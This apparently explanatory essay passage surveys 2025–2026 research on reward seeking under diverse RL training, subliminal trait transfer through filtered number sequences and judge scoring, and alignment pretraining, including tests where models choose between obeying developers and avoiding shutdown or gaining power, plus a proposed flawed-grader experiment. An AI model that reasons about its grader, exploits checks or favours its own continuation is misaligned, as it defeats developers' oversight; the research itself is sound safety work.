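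More varied training could discourage bad habits that work on only some tasks, but it may also encourage models to seek reward. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues (2026) predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, variety favours strategies that work everywhere, and seeking reward is one of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominate even if it is very rare at first.

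Suppose that each rewarded use of a habit doubles its odds, and that a model completes 20 tasks, two of each of ten kinds. A trick that works on only one kind is rewarded twice, so its odds grow fourfold. Working out what the grader rewards helps on all 20 tasks, so its odds grow about a million-fold. If all 20 tasks were of the same kind, the odds of both habits would grow equally, and whichever was more common at the start would stay more common.

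If the prediction is right, self-play has a problem, because the variety that Absolute Zero needs could also train the solver to reason about its grader. Python's checks are hard to manipulate in that loop, but the habit might carry over to tasks with weaker checks.

### Traits hidden in machine-made text

Training on a model's output can also pass on preferences that the output never mentions. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything but numbers and separators, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named cats more often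 than it had before training.

The starting point of the two models matters a great deal. Suppose that both begin with the same weights θ₀, and that the teacher's fondness for cats amounts to a small change Δ in those weights. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J measures how strongly the outputs respond to each weight. If the student now learns to copy those outputs, and training minimises the squared error, its first step changes its weights by

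ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by Δ:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or sideways, but never away, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from different weights, the student's outputs depend on its weights differently from the teacher's, so this guarantee no longer holds.

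In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much teacher and student models must have in common for a preference to pass between them. Using small language models from the Pythia family, they trained thousands of students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They trained control students on numbers from a model without such a preference. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among those students.

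| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Neither starting weights nor order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Not even the family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance, so the effect does not require the teacher and student to start from the same model. But it is far stronger when they do, and they nearly always do in a self-training loop.

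A filter that checks examples one at a time may find nothing to remove. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia models, these random numbers still passed on 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference, so much of the signal lay in the statistics of the whole collection. In OLMo models, they passed on only 5% to 36%.

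For this effect, the source of the data matters even when the content looks harmless. The risk depends on how closely the source is related to the model being trained, rather than on whether the source is human. Numbers generated by an unrelated model would be much safer than numbers generated by the model's own predecessor.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. They fine-tuned students with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Students acquired the preference only when this addition was neither too small nor too large, and did not acquire it when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt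 was empty. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all of a small model's weights, so researchers have not settled how much the training method matters.

These experiments cover a single round. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten rounds. In each round, a model continued number sequences, a filter removed every output that contained letters, and a fresh copy of the original Qwen model trained on what was left. Only the first model trained on text about owls. When asked to choose an animal, it mentioned owls every time. Its successor did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth model in the chain in 21.1%. The original Qwen model never did so in 300 answers.

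After the large first drop, the rate fell by only about a tenth per round on average. These figures combine three chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because an unusually large share of the first model's output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner. Starting each round from a fresh copy of the original model probably also weakened the trait, and a loop that kept training the same model would not reset the weights this way.

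Behavioural tests could miss the trait altogether. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-round models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction typical of owl-loving models.

A judge model can pass on a preference to another model just by scoring its outputs. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes experiments in which small models wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and training favoured the lists that a judge scored highest. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the probability it gave that list. In a matching run, the judge preferred a different animal.

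After 80 steps, the model's preference had shifted towards the animal its judge preferred in 17 of the 46 set-ups that Kim and Choi could evaluate. The shifts were tiny. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the matching runs, and the animals the models named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. But when the judges preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers instead of animals, some of those tendencies appeared in the models' answers.

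### What a base model reads about AI

The text used to train base models includes a great deal about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on.

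Each test question described a situation, such as an AI system designing its own successor, and gave the model two actions to choose from. One followed the developers' intentions, and the other served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. The added documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 questions, while another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the action that went against its developers.

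| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI misbehaving added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the worse action half the time, so the results of 45% and 51% may reflect indifference or confusion as much as bad values. The clearest finding is that the positive documents worked, even on questions they did not cover, although they made up only about 1% of the training text.

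Language models wrote all of the added documents, and adding them had a larger effect than removing most of the ordinary, largely human discussion of AI. In this experiment, then, a model could learn better conduct from machine-written text, and what was written about AI mattered more than who wrote it. Tice and colleagues still decided which actions the documents would present as good.

The effect also persisted after some further training. All four models learned from the same 2.15 million conversations and then from 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the positive documents chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

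The model that had read about AI misbehaving also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to train away. The base text can have a lasting effect, but it is not always obvious whether that effect will be good or bad.

Developers may not need to restart base training to use this method. When Tice and colleagues added positive documents only in the last 1% of base training, the model chose the worse action 15.2% of the time after the further training, compared with 13.2% when they added the documents throughout. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

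However, it gave no protection in a test of emergent misalignment, where training on narrowly unsafe examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Tice and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the kind of training Absolute Zero uses. Choosing the better of two described actions is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

### The same loop from different base models

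Shao and colleagues varied how long a model spent in a loop, and Tice and colleagues varied what a base model had read. No study has yet combined the two by running the same loop, with the same verifier, on base models whose training text differs in values.

Researchers could start with the four models that Tice and colleagues trained. They could run each one through a loop like Absolute Zero's, with identical settings and several random seeds, and repeat the tests of conduct every few dozen steps. They would also need a fifth run in which the positive documents stayed in the training data. If the positive model's good conduct faded in the ordinary loop but lasted in the fifth run, developers would know that the base text has to stay in the training data.

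The differences between the models might shrink, because Python would give all four the same feedback, or they might grow. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a follow-up to its alignment pretraining study, illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which behaviour that is common at the start earns more rewards and becomes more common. Two base models that behave slightly differently at the start could then end up behaving very differently, even with the same verifier.

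A second version of the experiment could use a checker with a deliberate flaw, like the one that accepted any response containing "Certainly". Base text about well-behaved AI might make a model slower to exploit the flaw, or less likely to misbehave elsewhere once it did. An experiment with a sound checker could not test this, because the model would have nothing to exploit.

The exercises would have to be easy, since the model trained on ordinary text solved only 35% of a set of school arithmetic problems after further training. Training each base model took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but Tice and colleagues have released the models, so other researchers would only have to run the loop.
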